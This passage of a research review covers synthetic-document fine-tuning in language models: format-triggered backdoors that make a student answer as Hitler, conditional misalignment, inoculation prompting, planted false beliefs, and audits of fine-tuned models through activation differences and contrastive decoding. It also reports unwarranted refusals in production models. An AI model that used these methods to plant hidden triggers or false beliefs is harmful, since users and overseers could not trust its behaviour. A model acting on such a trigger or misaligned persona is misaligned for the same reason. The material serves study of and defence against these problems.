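The first term on the right is large and negative, because an assistant is very unlikely to be Hitler. Each fact adds a small positive amount. If every fact adds about the same amount k, and these are the only two candidates, the probability of c after n facts is 1 / (1 + e^−(b + kn)), where b is that first term. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for a while and then climbing quickly.

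Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, found a curve of this shape without fine-tuning. They put the biographical facts into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, and after about ten of them the model began to identify as Hitler. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. So the facts alone can select the persona, at least in a prompt. Fine-tuning could still work differently, and other models of how evidence accumulates would predict a similar curve.

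The question-and-answer format might also contribute, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes controls for it. The experiments measured how far biographical facts in a prompt led a model to favour positions that a historical figure had held. Researchers kept the chat format but replaced the figure's facts with facts about 14 other figures, or with neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica. In one set of results, the effect was 0.88 with the right facts, 0.67 with other people's and 0.33 with neutral text from Wikipedia, so much of it did not depend on whose biography the model received. In another set, it was 1.18 with the right facts and slightly below zero with either replacement.

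Shuffled facts would also make a good matched control for a planted-character corpus, because they keep the author, the format and the biographical subject and remove only the coherent person. The effect of shuffling varied so much between these two sets of results that researchers would need to run the control for each new student.

### When a format switches the character on

In one version of the biographical dataset, a formatting instruction triggers the character. All 90 questions ask for the answer between a start tag and an end tag. Betley and colleagues mixed them with about 3,000 harmless examples whose answers the student had written before training. Training on this mix produced a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The student normally identified as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for the tags, it answered as Hitler would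 and became broadly misaligned.

The planted examples are only about 3% of this mixture, and the format marks every one of them. The rest are the student's own answers, which contain little new for it to learn. In synthetic document finetuning, the generator's style can also mark the documents about the character. A habitual phrase is a less obvious marker than a pair of tags, but a student that can learn to connect a persona with tags could perhaps also connect it with a phrase.

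Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retrained this student and found that its answers depended heavily on the prompt. With the tags and no system prompt, it named itself as Hitler in 31% of answers. They then tried *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that explains the unwanted behaviour, so that the behaviour is less likely to become part of the student's normal character. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Of ten students, four never named themselves as Hitler afterwards and three did so in at most 1% of answers. One did not improve, and they excluded it from the rest of the analysis.

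When Dubiński and colleagues put the same instruction back into the prompt, nearly every answer gave Hitler's name. Similar instructions, such as "When roleplaying, be funny!", also brought the persona back, as did instructions with the opposite meaning. The rates varied widely between students that differed only in their random seed. With the instruction to be funny, some students never claimed to be Hitler, while others claimed it in 90% of answers. A second inoculation instruction, which referred to well-known people of the twentieth century, suppressed the persona in every run unless the test prompt was very similar to the training prompt.

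### Behaviour that appears only near the training data

The same pattern can arise without a planned trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmful and harmless data, then asked the models eight open-ended questions commonly used to test for emergent misalignment. The models usually passed. The researchers then repeated the questions with some feature of the harmful data added.

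| Training data and student | Added cue | Harmful answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | A fishing trip in place of a road trip, in one question | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | A request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4.1) | The same | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
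| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 chat examples (GPT-4o) | The same | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Wording about preparing a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The recipes are the most useful case for studying generator artifacts because GPT-4.1 generated both the poisonous and the safe ones, in the same form. The student therefore could not have separated them by the generator's style, and learned to separate them by whether they involved fish. The effect was modest. Harmful answers made up 4.3% of responses to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% of responses to one about a seafood dinner party, but none of the responses to the ordinary version of either question. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* also reproduced the effect on Qwen3-14B, with poison in about 30% of the fish recipes.

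The mixtures of code and chat are harder to interpret. Insecure code differs from ordinary conversation in subject, format and source, and a request for a Python string resembles insecure code in more than one way, so any of these similarities could be the cue. The teaching experiment has a better control, since GPT-4.1 students trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the wording about a class. GPT-4o students trained on the same requests for insecure code reached only 0.3% with that wording, so a well-controlled result may not carry over to another model.

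Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a student can lower its training loss either by changing its behaviour everywhere or by changing it only where the prompt resembles the training examples. Harmless data penalises the general change but leaves the conditional one mostly intact. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) explores the related idea that how far a behaviour spreads depends on which persona the training context evokes and how that persona relates to the model's default one.

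Production models also show links of this sort. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) attributes them to the separate blocks of data, each with its own formatting, that developers combine after pretraining. An automated search of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, found behaviours in the wrong context, such as unwarranted refusals, in all of them. Small changes to the prompt wording made little difference.

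### The author of the training answers

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained student models to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, under a system prompt that asked for this. They built two datasets from the same 6,000 questions, one with answers written by GPT-4.1 and the other with answers written by Qwen3-32B. Since a model learns almost nothing from its own unaltered output, they discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a".

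They then gave the trained GPT-4.1 students the usual test questions, using the system prompt from training. The student trained on GPT-4.1's own falsehoods gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the one trained on Qwen's. With a similar but harmless system prompt, or one that asked for correct answers, the student trained on its own falsehoods gave no harmful answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also did much better when trained on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

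The two generators may have produced different kinds of lies, so style is not the only possible cause. A further test trained DeepSeek and Qwen students on five grades of data, from close to the student's own writing to far from it. Misalignment increased with the data's negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the text was under the student model before training. A generator's unfamiliar phrasing would raise this value even if the content stayed the same, but unfamiliar content would raise it too.

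The form of the answers mattered too. DeepSeek students trained on Qwen's falsehoods gave harmful answers 18.4% of the time under the training system prompt. When Qwen reasoned before each answer and the students also trained on that reasoning, the rate fell to 3.1%. When the reasoning was removed but its empty tags were kept, the rate was still only 6.3%. Dubiński and colleagues think the tags alone may have had an effect, though answers that Qwen wrote after reasoning could differ in other ways.

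### Asking the same question with and without the cue

These experiments suggest a test for any planted-character corpus: ask each question once in ordinary form and once with a feature of the training data added, while the content of the question stays the same. Let B be the rate of the planted behaviour, S the student trained on the character and C a student trained on a matched control corpus. The quantity to measure is

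[B_S(with cue) − B_S(without cue)] − [B_C(with cue) − B_C(without cue)]

The second bracket removes any effect the cue has on a student that never learned the character. For example, a question about quick money at sea might lead any model to talk more about smuggling.

A test for generator style would use the generator's own phrasing as the cue. Researchers could have people write the questions and the generator rewrite them, then check that both versions mean the same thing. A third version by a different model would show whether the student responds to that generator in particular or to machine-written prose in general. Dubiński and colleagues tested topics, formats and instructions as cues, but not a generator's prose, so the strength of any such effect is unknown.

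If the planted behaviour appears at similar rates in both versions, the student has probably learned it as part of its general character. If it appears only in the version with the generator's phrasing, the style has become a trigger. The cue has to be something the character would ignore, so for the X100 student it can't mention an evaluation.

Low rates without the cue can also mean that the student has learned little of anything. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. The rates on the training subject and on another subject followed

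Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Learning rate, weight decay and length of training mostly moved the models along one line, which fitted well for all 14 pairs of subjects they plotted together. A student with a weaker effect outside its training subject had therefore often just learned the behaviour less well. If cues work as subjects do, which nobody has shown, researchers should compare corpora only between students that show the behaviour equally often with the cue present.

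A negative result applies only to the cues tested, and few people would have thought to test an instruction to be funny as a trigger for Hitler. Averaging over questions can also hide a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found that on some questions, harmful answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined, while the overall rate kept rising. The test therefore needs several questions, several cues and several student models trained from different random seeds.

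It also can't identify the cause of a behaviour that appears in both versions, since a generator's tone could change the student everywhere. Only a comparison with the control student's overall rate of the behaviour would show such a change.

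## Implanted false facts, and whether realism and variety of the documents matter

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of synthetic documents matter by changing many features, one at a time, and retraining the student after each change. They planted false facts rather than characters, which makes the results easier to score. If the student has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, its recipes should give the wrong temperature.

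### Measuring how deeply a student holds a belief

They chose 24 false facts of varying plausibility and usually planted one in each student. Nine were egregious, such as the claim that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall. Five were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete absorbs methane to seal its own cracks. Five concerned events before the student's knowledge cutoff, such as a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas, and five concerned later events. The later events are a weaker test because the model's answers often treated the false versions as plausible even before it was trained on them.

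Some tests used direct questions about the fact, either open-ended or with a choice between two answers. In a harder direct test, called context comparison, the student read one description of a world where the fact holds and one of the real world, then judged which was more likely to be true. In indirect tests, the cake student had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Slocum and colleagues also put the students under pressure, for example by having another model argue against the fact for four turns.

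Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether an answer fitted the false version or the true one. On the open questions, ambiguous answers didn't count, so

belief rate = F / (F + T)

where F and T are the numbers of answers that fit the false and true versions. This rate can rise without any more false answers. If a student goes from 20 false, 20 true and 60 ambiguous answers to 20 false, 5 true and 75 ambiguous, its belief rate goes from 50% to 80%. A student could plausibly pick up vagueness from a chat model's prose, so anyone who compares writing styles with this measure should report the ambiguous answers too. Sutradhar and Roger avoid the problem by dividing by all the questions.

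Most students believed their planted fact, used it in the indirect tasks and defended it under pressure, but belief in the egregious facts was inconsistent. One student applied an inverse cube law of gravity in physics problems, then correctly called the law false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The probability that the untrained model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variance between facts on most measures. Because much of the variation came from the facts themselves, two corpora are hard to compare unless they plant the same ones.

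### Consistency, directness and realism

For their main test of document quality, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, referred to the fact only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as a placeholder where a name should be. Claude then revised the documents with a different aim each time. Belief rose substantially when the revisions made the documents more consistent with the universe context or more direct in stating its content, but revising for realism helped much less.

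The realism revision probably left much of the style in place, because Claude did the revising and could replace a placeholder with a name while still writing like Claude. In a separate check, Slocum and colleagues asked models to rate how synthetic the documents looked after successive rounds of general revision. Llama, the model they trained, barely changed its ratings, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated the revised documents as more synthetic than the drafts. The realism test may therefore have compared two corpora that both looked machine-written. It is good evidence that placeholders do little harm, but it can't establish whether style matters or how a student would respond to human prose.

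They also tried several broader changes to the training text.

| Change to the training text | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Plain explanatory text in place of documents, with the number of tokens matched | Lower |
| Chats in place of documents, training on the assistant's turns only | Lower |
| Chats in place of documents, training on both the user's and the assistant's turns | About the same |
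| A second round of revision | The same or slightly lower |
| Fewer distinct documents, repeated for the same number of training steps | Little change for plausible facts, lower for egregious ones |

Half of each chat is openly in an assistant's voice, yet the chats planted facts about as well as documents did. This suggests that assistant framing has little effect on whether a factual belief takes hold. Repetition could greatly weaken belief in an implausible fact. On the open questions, belief in an invented programming convention was 80% with 40,000 distinct documents but 50% with 2,000.

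### Credible sources and technical language

A student might also believe a claim more readily if it comes from a respected source. To test this, Slocum and colleagues had Claude lightly edit their finished corpus into three versions: one that attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, one that attributed them to plausible invented ones, and one that removed all affiliations. Belief was about the same in all three.

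A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, which lowered belief on some tests, particularly context comparison. This is the closest of these experiments to a style ablation, but the cause of the drop is unclear. The descriptions in the context comparison test are highly technical, so their wording was unfamiliar to a student trained on plain language. The rewriting was also less precise than a change of names and often made the documents more generic, so it may have removed content as well.

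Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both students a plain and a technical version of the test. If the problem is a mismatch in wording, each student should do better on the version that resembles its training text. If the rewriting removed content, the student trained on plain language should do worse than the other student on both versions.

### Variety and indirect questions

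The experiment on variety kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. The lowest setting used one prompt, and the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. More prompts made little difference on the direct tests but greatly improved results on the indirect ones.

This pattern helps to tell recitation from integration. A student model that has memorised "cakes bake at 450°F" can answer a direct question about oven temperature, but to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs it also has to connect the temperature to wear on the oven, and that wear to the budget. Direct questions alone would make a repetitive corpus look as good as a varied one. Berglund and colleagues saw a similar gap with invented chatbots, whose descriptions were easier for a model to recall than to act on.

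The varied corpus may also have made the indirect questions easier because it contained something close to the answers. With more prompts, the generator is more likely to write about kitchen safety or oven maintenance. Removing every document that mentions maintenance before training, then asking about maintenance, would show how much the student inferred. Comparisons with the lowest setting are also confounded because the kind of text changes along with its variety.

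The same gap is likely to matter for planted characters. A student trained on a repetitive corpus about X100 might correctly describe the company's habit of marking tests with a section sign but fail to print the sign. Mode collapse in the generator could cause this failure, and a quiz about X100 wouldn't detect it. Mode collapse could also confound a comparison between two generators. If one repeats itself more, its student may do worse on indirect tests even if the generator's tone and phrasing have no effect.

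Sutradhar and Roger varied the documents for each fact by combining 18 document types with six registers, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact, such as stating it outright or mentioning it in passing. That gives 1,296 combinations for about 500 documents. They didn't test how much each kind of variation contributed, but they varied the number of documents per fact in a small experiment with 40 training facts. The original model acted on unseen facts without citing the prompt in 8% of answers. The student did so in 21% after training on one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

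Training on more facts seemed to help more. On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate was 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. But every fact had 100 documents, so the corpus also grew a hundredfold. Slocum and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about variety because it kept the number of documents fixed.

### Documents that look synthetic

Student models can learn from documents that they would identify as synthetic if asked. Slocum and colleagues showed the original Llama model 40 training documents per fact and asked how synthetic they looked. For most facts, it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic and false. Training on the documents still changed the model's beliefs.

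Llama gave these ratings when prompted, so they don't show whether it represents a document as synthetic during training. It may not, or it may do so with little effect on what it learns; Slocum and colleagues leave both possibilities open. In either case, a student can believe a claim made in recognisably artificial prose. The prose could still have other effects on the student, since the ratings concern only the documents and the tests measured only belief in the fact.

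After training, the students rated documents about the fact they had learned as more realistic than the original model did. For some of the more plausible facts, they rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. This may be because they now believed the content, or because they had grown used to the generator's style. Having the students rate documents by the same generator about a fact they hadn't learned would help to distinguish these explanations, since belief in one fact shouldn't make documents about another look more realistic.

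Explicit warnings also had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the models could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy from the warnings.

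One kind of framing did prevent belief altogether. Slocum and colleagues trained the student on chats with a system prompt that contained a list of the false facts, labeled as false, and an instruction to pretend they were true. When they tested the student without the system prompt, it believed none of the planted facts. A similar instruction at the top of documents reduced belief but didn't eliminate it for the more plausible facts.

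They suggest that the student learned the false answers as part of a role, without changing its usual beliefs. This fits the persona-selection account. A simpler explanation is that the system prompt contained the facts, so the student could copy them without storing them. Copying probably isn't the whole explanation, because the longer warning on documents also summarised the false facts and the student still came to believe the plausible ones. But the comparison isn't exact, because the warnings came with documents, while the system prompt came with chats.

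### Keeping the fact out of unrelated answers

Slocum and colleagues also tested how much the web pages and the masked tag each help keep the planted fact out of unrelated answers. One of their false facts was that an FDA committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A student model might mention Relyvrio if asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy.

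The web pages reduced these mentions, and the tag reduced them further. The mentions probably occur because so many training documents begin with the implanted fact, which lets a student lower its loss by always expecting it. With the tag, the student can learn to expect the fact only when the tag is present. Without the web pages, mentions went up again. Training the student to produce the tag, instead of masking it, weakened belief in the fact on some tests.

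The students believed the facts even though the test questions never included the tag, so the tag controlled only when a student brought up a fact without being asked. The Hitler persona in the previous section, by contrast, appeared mainly when the prompt contained the formatting tags or something similar. Like the tag, a generator's style might affect how often a student mentions a fact without affecting whether it believes the fact.

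Slocum and colleagues report that these measures had little effect on the depth of belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used five of the same false facts, found that steps to reduce the traces of training also affected belief scores, so the trade-off between reducing traces and preserving belief may depend on the details.

The same experiments turned up a probable case of a generator artifact changing what a student says. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a student often revealed the planted fact. Slocum and colleagues think the question works because the synthetic documents contain many words of surprise, and they advise researchers to keep the generator from describing a planted fact as surprising. But they didn't retrain a student on a corpus without those words, and some of the facts are surprising no matter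 how a document describes them.

### Learning which sources to trust

The finding that credible names make no difference seems to conflict with an earlier experiment on source reliability. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave aliases to 4,000 famous people. A "definition" linked an alias to a name, as in "xyz Cleopatra", and a set of questions and answers used only the alias. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

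Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on this material, then on new definitions with new aliases and no questions. All the new definitions were correct, but the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had the reliable tag, even though it had learned to predict both sorts of definition equally well. Since the tags were random strings, the difference must have come from the first stage of training. They call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the model has learned which texts to learn from although the training objective doesn't require it.

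Part of the mechanism may lie in the gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model's parameters. Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_Q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. One small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

−η · (g_D · g_Q)

so the model learns more about the question when the two gradients point in similar directions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this for new aliases during the first stage of training. The gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. They consider the explanation incomplete, partly because they don't know what causes the alignment.

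The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs with different random seeds. It grew as the tags became better predictors of accuracy, and the model put more weight on a tag that was right 95% of the time than on whether a particular definition agreed with the answers. Puzzlingly, when asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that had a completely new tag than with those that had the reliable one. Combining the two stages of training reversed this pattern. The experiments used only toy datasets, so the effect may be different in realistic text.

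The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model direct evidence about each source by including questions that the source got right or wrong. Slocum and colleagues changed the names in their documents and relied on whatever the model had learned in pretraining about who is credible. A random tag that perfectly predicts accuracy is also a much clearer signal than the name of a university somewhere in a 500-token document.

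The amount of training could also have hidden an effect. Slocum and colleagues made their changes to a corpus of 40,000 documents, but belief typically began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. If credible names only help a student learn a fact sooner, the difference could have disappeared by the end of training. A test with about 5,000 documents would be more sensitive, at least for the plausible facts.

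A generator's style could have the same effect as the tags. A student trained on a lot of accurate text from one generator might learn more readily from other documents in that style. To test this, researchers could replace the tags with two generators, one writing correct definitions and the other writing false ones, and swap their roles in half the runs. Both generators would then write new, correct definitions. If the student learned more from the generator that had been accurate, it would have learned to treat style as a sign of reliability.

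### From facts to style and characters

Some evidence suggests that a student can recall a planted fact without the generator's wording. Slocum and colleagues trained their students on English documents, then asked the open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and belief was about as strong as in English. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses didn't weaken it either. Both changes should have weakened the belief if a habitual English phrase had become its trigger.

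These experiments don't separate the effect of the planted fact from the effect of the generator's style as a whole. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the documents for most of them, and Claude also made the revisions. In the notation introduced earlier, almost every version has c = 1 and s = 1, so the experiments compare different edits of one model family's prose. None of the ablations compares generators or uses human-written documents about the facts. Sutradhar and Roger found similar trends with Qwen, Llama and OLMo students, but Claude models wrote the documents for all of them, so those results don't separate the two effects either.

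This confound may not matter much for facts, since Claude's tone carries no information about oven temperatures and the untrained model is a reasonable baseline for most of the claims. It matters more for traits such as warmth or caution. Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated facts, and that larger belief systems or values may behave differently.

The results on consistency and variety are more likely to carry over to planting a character. A student has to learn what X100 does before it can act like X100, so contradictory or repetitive documents should also make a character harder to plant. The results on realism and credibility are less likely to carry over, because those tests measured only whether the student believed a claim. A student could believe every statement about X100 in either of two differently written corpora and still learn a different manner from each.

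## An invented expert recovered from fine-tuned models

A model fine-tuned to learn a planted fact may also learn the names, figures and phrases that surrounded it in the training text. Questions about the fact won't uncover these, but researchers can look for them by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, using either the models' internal activity or their next-word predictions. Both comparisons reveal a good deal about the training text. Comparing predictions also repeatedly produced an invented scientist, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to plant.

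### Traces on unrelated text

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, researchers ran a student and its original model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and subtracted one model's activations from the other's. For the token at position j, they averaged the difference over the N samples:

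δⱼ = (1/N) Σₓ [h_student(x, j) − h_original(x, j)]

Here h is the middle-layer activation and x is a sample. The analysis mainly used the first five tokens of each sample. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning adds regardless of the input.

The researchers interpreted the shift by inserting it into the model's activations while the model read a prompt of repeated words, and recording which tokens the model predicted. At the most informative position, roughly 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the student. For a Gemma model trained on the false baking advice, the top token was "Culinary". The researchers also tried *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the shift to the student's activations while it writes. When they asked the steered cake student for a joke about a barista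 and a quantum physicist, it produced a heading about a cake-baking method.

The researchers tested 33 students, built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had each learned one of five false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. An agent built on GPT-5 then tried to identify the subject of each student's training, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. For the false facts, an answer that named only the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific planted details.

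| What the agent had | Students with a grade of 2 or more | Students with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The traces, plus five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| The traces only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty questions to the models, without the traces | 39% | 1% |

The traces therefore revealed the subject of the training far more often than its details. They also seem specific to narrow training, because the same method detected little or nothing after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

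A readable trace might still be a by-product that the student never uses. To test this, the researchers edited the student's activations as it read:

h_edited = P · h_original + (I − P) · h_student, with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ. The edit replaces that part of the student's activation with the original model's and leaves the rest unchanged. In three small models, the edit made students worse at predicting their own training documents. On ordinary web text, it made the Qwen and Llama students slightly better and the Gemma students slightly worse, though edits along unrelated directions hurt the Gemma students about as much. The researchers conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting, since it helps students predict their training documents and mostly hurts their predictions on other text.

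### A shared topic or a shared writer

The researchers attribute the shift to a concept shared by all of a student's training samples, such as baking. But the same Claude pipeline also wrote every document in the cake corpus, so a constant shift could encode the topic, the pipeline's artifacts, or both.

Some of the recovered tokens are ambiguous in this way. "Culinary" names the topic, but the cake student's list also included "masterful", and the researchers mention "precision" as a token that this kind of training would reveal. Neither word expresses a planted claim about cakes, and both would suit the inflated prose Claude wrote for the training chats about baking temperatures.

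The student model with a preference for cats is an exception. Its training text contained only numbers, yet its shift pointed to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", so the trace can't have come from a topic mentioned in the text. But this is only one model, and its training data looked nothing like synthetic documents.

The false-fact students offer a way to separate the two sources, because their topics differ while the pipeline stays much the same. For students built on one original model, the shift for topic t can be written as

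δ_t = g + τ_t

where τ_t is the part due to the topic and g is the part common to all five corpora. If the five shifts point in similar directions, g is large. It would include the document formats as well as the writer's habits, so the researchers would also need students trained on documents about the same topics, in the same formats, by a different generator. Any part of g that changed with the generator would be its artifact.

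### Adding unrelated text

If the shift comes from overfitting to uniform documents, a more varied training set should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web pages. Adding even 4,000 pages reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade never rose above 2.

Adding 4,000 pages of unrelated text to the smallest Llama model's training data reduced the traces to the level of an untrained model, but it also made the student less likely to accept the planted fact. This belief weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma students. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the traces and the belief. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted content.

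The main training recipe of Slocum and colleagues already uses equal numbers of documents and web pages, so students trained that way should show much fainter traces than the 20 false-fact students did. But fainter traces don't necessarily mean that a student has learned less about the generator, because the researchers measured the shift on web text, which the added pages train the student to process normally. If the generator's style has become a cue, the shift may still appear on text in that style.

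The researchers found that the smaller shift in these students had less effect on how well they predicted the synthetic documents. This could mean that the students have fewer artifacts, or that their response to the documents now lies in a different direction. Measuring the activation differences on two versions of a neutral text, one written by people and one by the generator, would help distinguish these explanations.

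### Contrastive decoding

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) compared the models' predictions instead of their activations for the same 20 false-fact students. Their method needs both models' next-token probabilities, but no access to either model's internals.

They left out the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant, so the student simply continued a piece of text. They also gave it almost nothing to continue, only an empty string or one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It". After such an opening the original model has no strong expectation about what comes next, which leaves the most room for anything that fine-tuning added. At each step they scored every candidate token x by

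log score(x) = (1 + β) log p_student(x) − β log p_original(x)

and sampled the next token in proportion to its score. With β = 0 this is ordinary sampling from the student. A larger β favours tokens that fine-tuning has made more probable. The general technique, *contrastive decoding*, is older and has other uses, such as making text less toxic.

Suppose that the student gives the token "Elena" a probability of 0.20 and the token "the" a probability of 0.40, while the original model gives them 0.02 and 0.50. With β = 1, the value that Brzozowski and colleagues used by default, the score is the square of the student's probability divided by the original model's:

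- "Elena": 0.20² / 0.02 = 2.0
- "the": 0.40² / 0.50 = 0.32

If these were the only two options, ordinary sampling would pick "Elena" a third of the time, and contrastive decoding would pick it about 86% of the time.

The division can also give nonsensical tokens high scores. A token with a probability of 0.03 in the student and 0.0001 in the original model would score 9, higher than both of the others. Brzozowski and colleagues therefore excluded any token whose probability in the student was less than a tenth of the most probable token's. If "the" is the most probable token, the cutoff is 0.04, which excludes the 0.03 token.

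A language model summarised 50 texts generated by each student, and another model graded the summary. A grade of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the planted content. Sixteen of the 20 students averaged 4 or more, while summaries based on the activation traces averaged 2.42 under the same rules. The students' texts included details such as the 12–0 vote for Relyvrio and the claim that it slowed patients' decline by 37%.

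The contrast matters more for larger models. Without it, the small Gemma students still averaged 3.71, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen students averaged only 1.82. A large student can therefore retain a lot of its training text without showing much of it in ordinary output.

### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

The same invented expert appeared in texts from models fine-tuned on each of the five corpora. She had a different profession each time. Brzozowski and colleagues counted how often her name occurred in the training documents and in 200 generated texts per corpus, 50 from each of four fine-tuned models.

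| Planted false fact | Her role in the students' texts | Training documents that name her | Students' texts that name her |
|---|---|---|---|
| An FDA committee unanimously backed Relyvrio | Chair of the committee | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment | Chief technology officer | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete absorbs methane | Materials chemist | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas voters removed abortion protections | Political communication researcher | 24.6% | 25.0% |
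| Cakes bake at 450°F | Baking researcher | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The facts that the experimenters chose for these corpora don't include Rodriguez. Brzozowski and colleagues attribute her to mode collapse in the generator and argue that the student models learned about her along with the planted fact.

To check the counting, they also searched for Dr. Marina Castelletti, an invented scientist whom the experimenters had deliberately planted in the Roman concrete corpus. Her name was in 98.9% of those documents and in none of the others. Her presence may explain why Rodriguez was much rarer in the concrete students' texts, since either name could fill the same role.

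The figure 47% also turned up in texts about Relyvrio, code comments and Roman concrete, though it isn't in the list of planted facts for any of them. A Dr. Michael Chen appeared in the texts about Relyvrio and code comments, and students of all five corpora overused "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking". These details are likely artifacts too, but Brzozowski and colleagues report a count in the training documents only for Rodriguez.

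The repetition was so conspicuous that in 6 of the 20 summaries, the summarising model concluded, unprompted, that the training data was synthetic or invented, sometimes because one author seemed to work in several incompatible fields. An auditing method could therefore do well on planted characters by detecting habits that a persona formed in pretraining wouldn't have.

The two percentages in each row of the table are less comparable than they look. Contrastive decoding exaggerates whatever fine-tuning made more probable, so the 48% is a poor guide to how often the Relyvrio students would name Rodriguez in ordinary use. Brzozowski and colleagues call the rates broadly proportional in the first four corpora. The correlation across those four is about 0.6, which is weak evidence from so few points, and it becomes slightly negative when the cake corpus is included.

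### The cake corpus

The cake corpus is the closest thing in this study to a control because it almost never mentions Rodriguez. If it had the usual 40,000 documents, only about 200 of them contained her name. Yet the students trained on it produced her name more often than any others, the opposite of what should happen if students learn the name from their documents.

In an appendix, Brzozowski and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how the corpora were made. The generator wrote each corpus in two steps, a first generation and then an "augmentation". A different model version may have added Rodriguez while augmenting the cake documents, in which case a search of the documents from the first step would miss her. But the paper presents its counts as covering the training documents. If the search covered earlier drafts instead, the other four rates may not describe the students' training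 data either.

They also point out that the cake corpus has a date in its file path that three of the other corpora lack. But the code-comment corpus has the same date, and Rodriguez appears in more than half of its documents, so the date alone can't explain the difference. They leave the anomaly unresolved because they can't explain it from the released files.

Contrastive decoding may be part of the explanation. After the word "Dr.", many first names are plausible and none is very probable, so a fairly uncommon name can pass the cutoff. For example, if the student gives "Elena" a probability of 0.05 and "Sarah" 0.10, while the original model gives them 0.002 and 0.05, the rarer name scores much higher, at 1.25 versus 0.2. A few hundred documents could conceivably cause a shift of that size, though nobody has measured it.

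Alternatively, the original models may already tend to produce the name. Dividing by the original model's probability doesn't rule this out. If both models give "Elena" a probability of 0.3, its score with β = 1 is 0.3² / 0.3 = 0.3, the same as in ordinary sampling. Fine-tuning might have taught the cake students only to write professional documents with a named author, and the name itself might have come from the original models. This would fit one of the summaries, which describes a cake student that also credited Rodriguez with work in molecular biology and medieval studies, fields unlikely to come up in documents about baking.

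On the other hand, the students came from three developers, whose models would all need to default to the same name. That could happen if their training data included enough text by Claude. Brzozowski and colleagues don't report how often the models produce the name before fine-tuning, so the question remains open for all five corpora.

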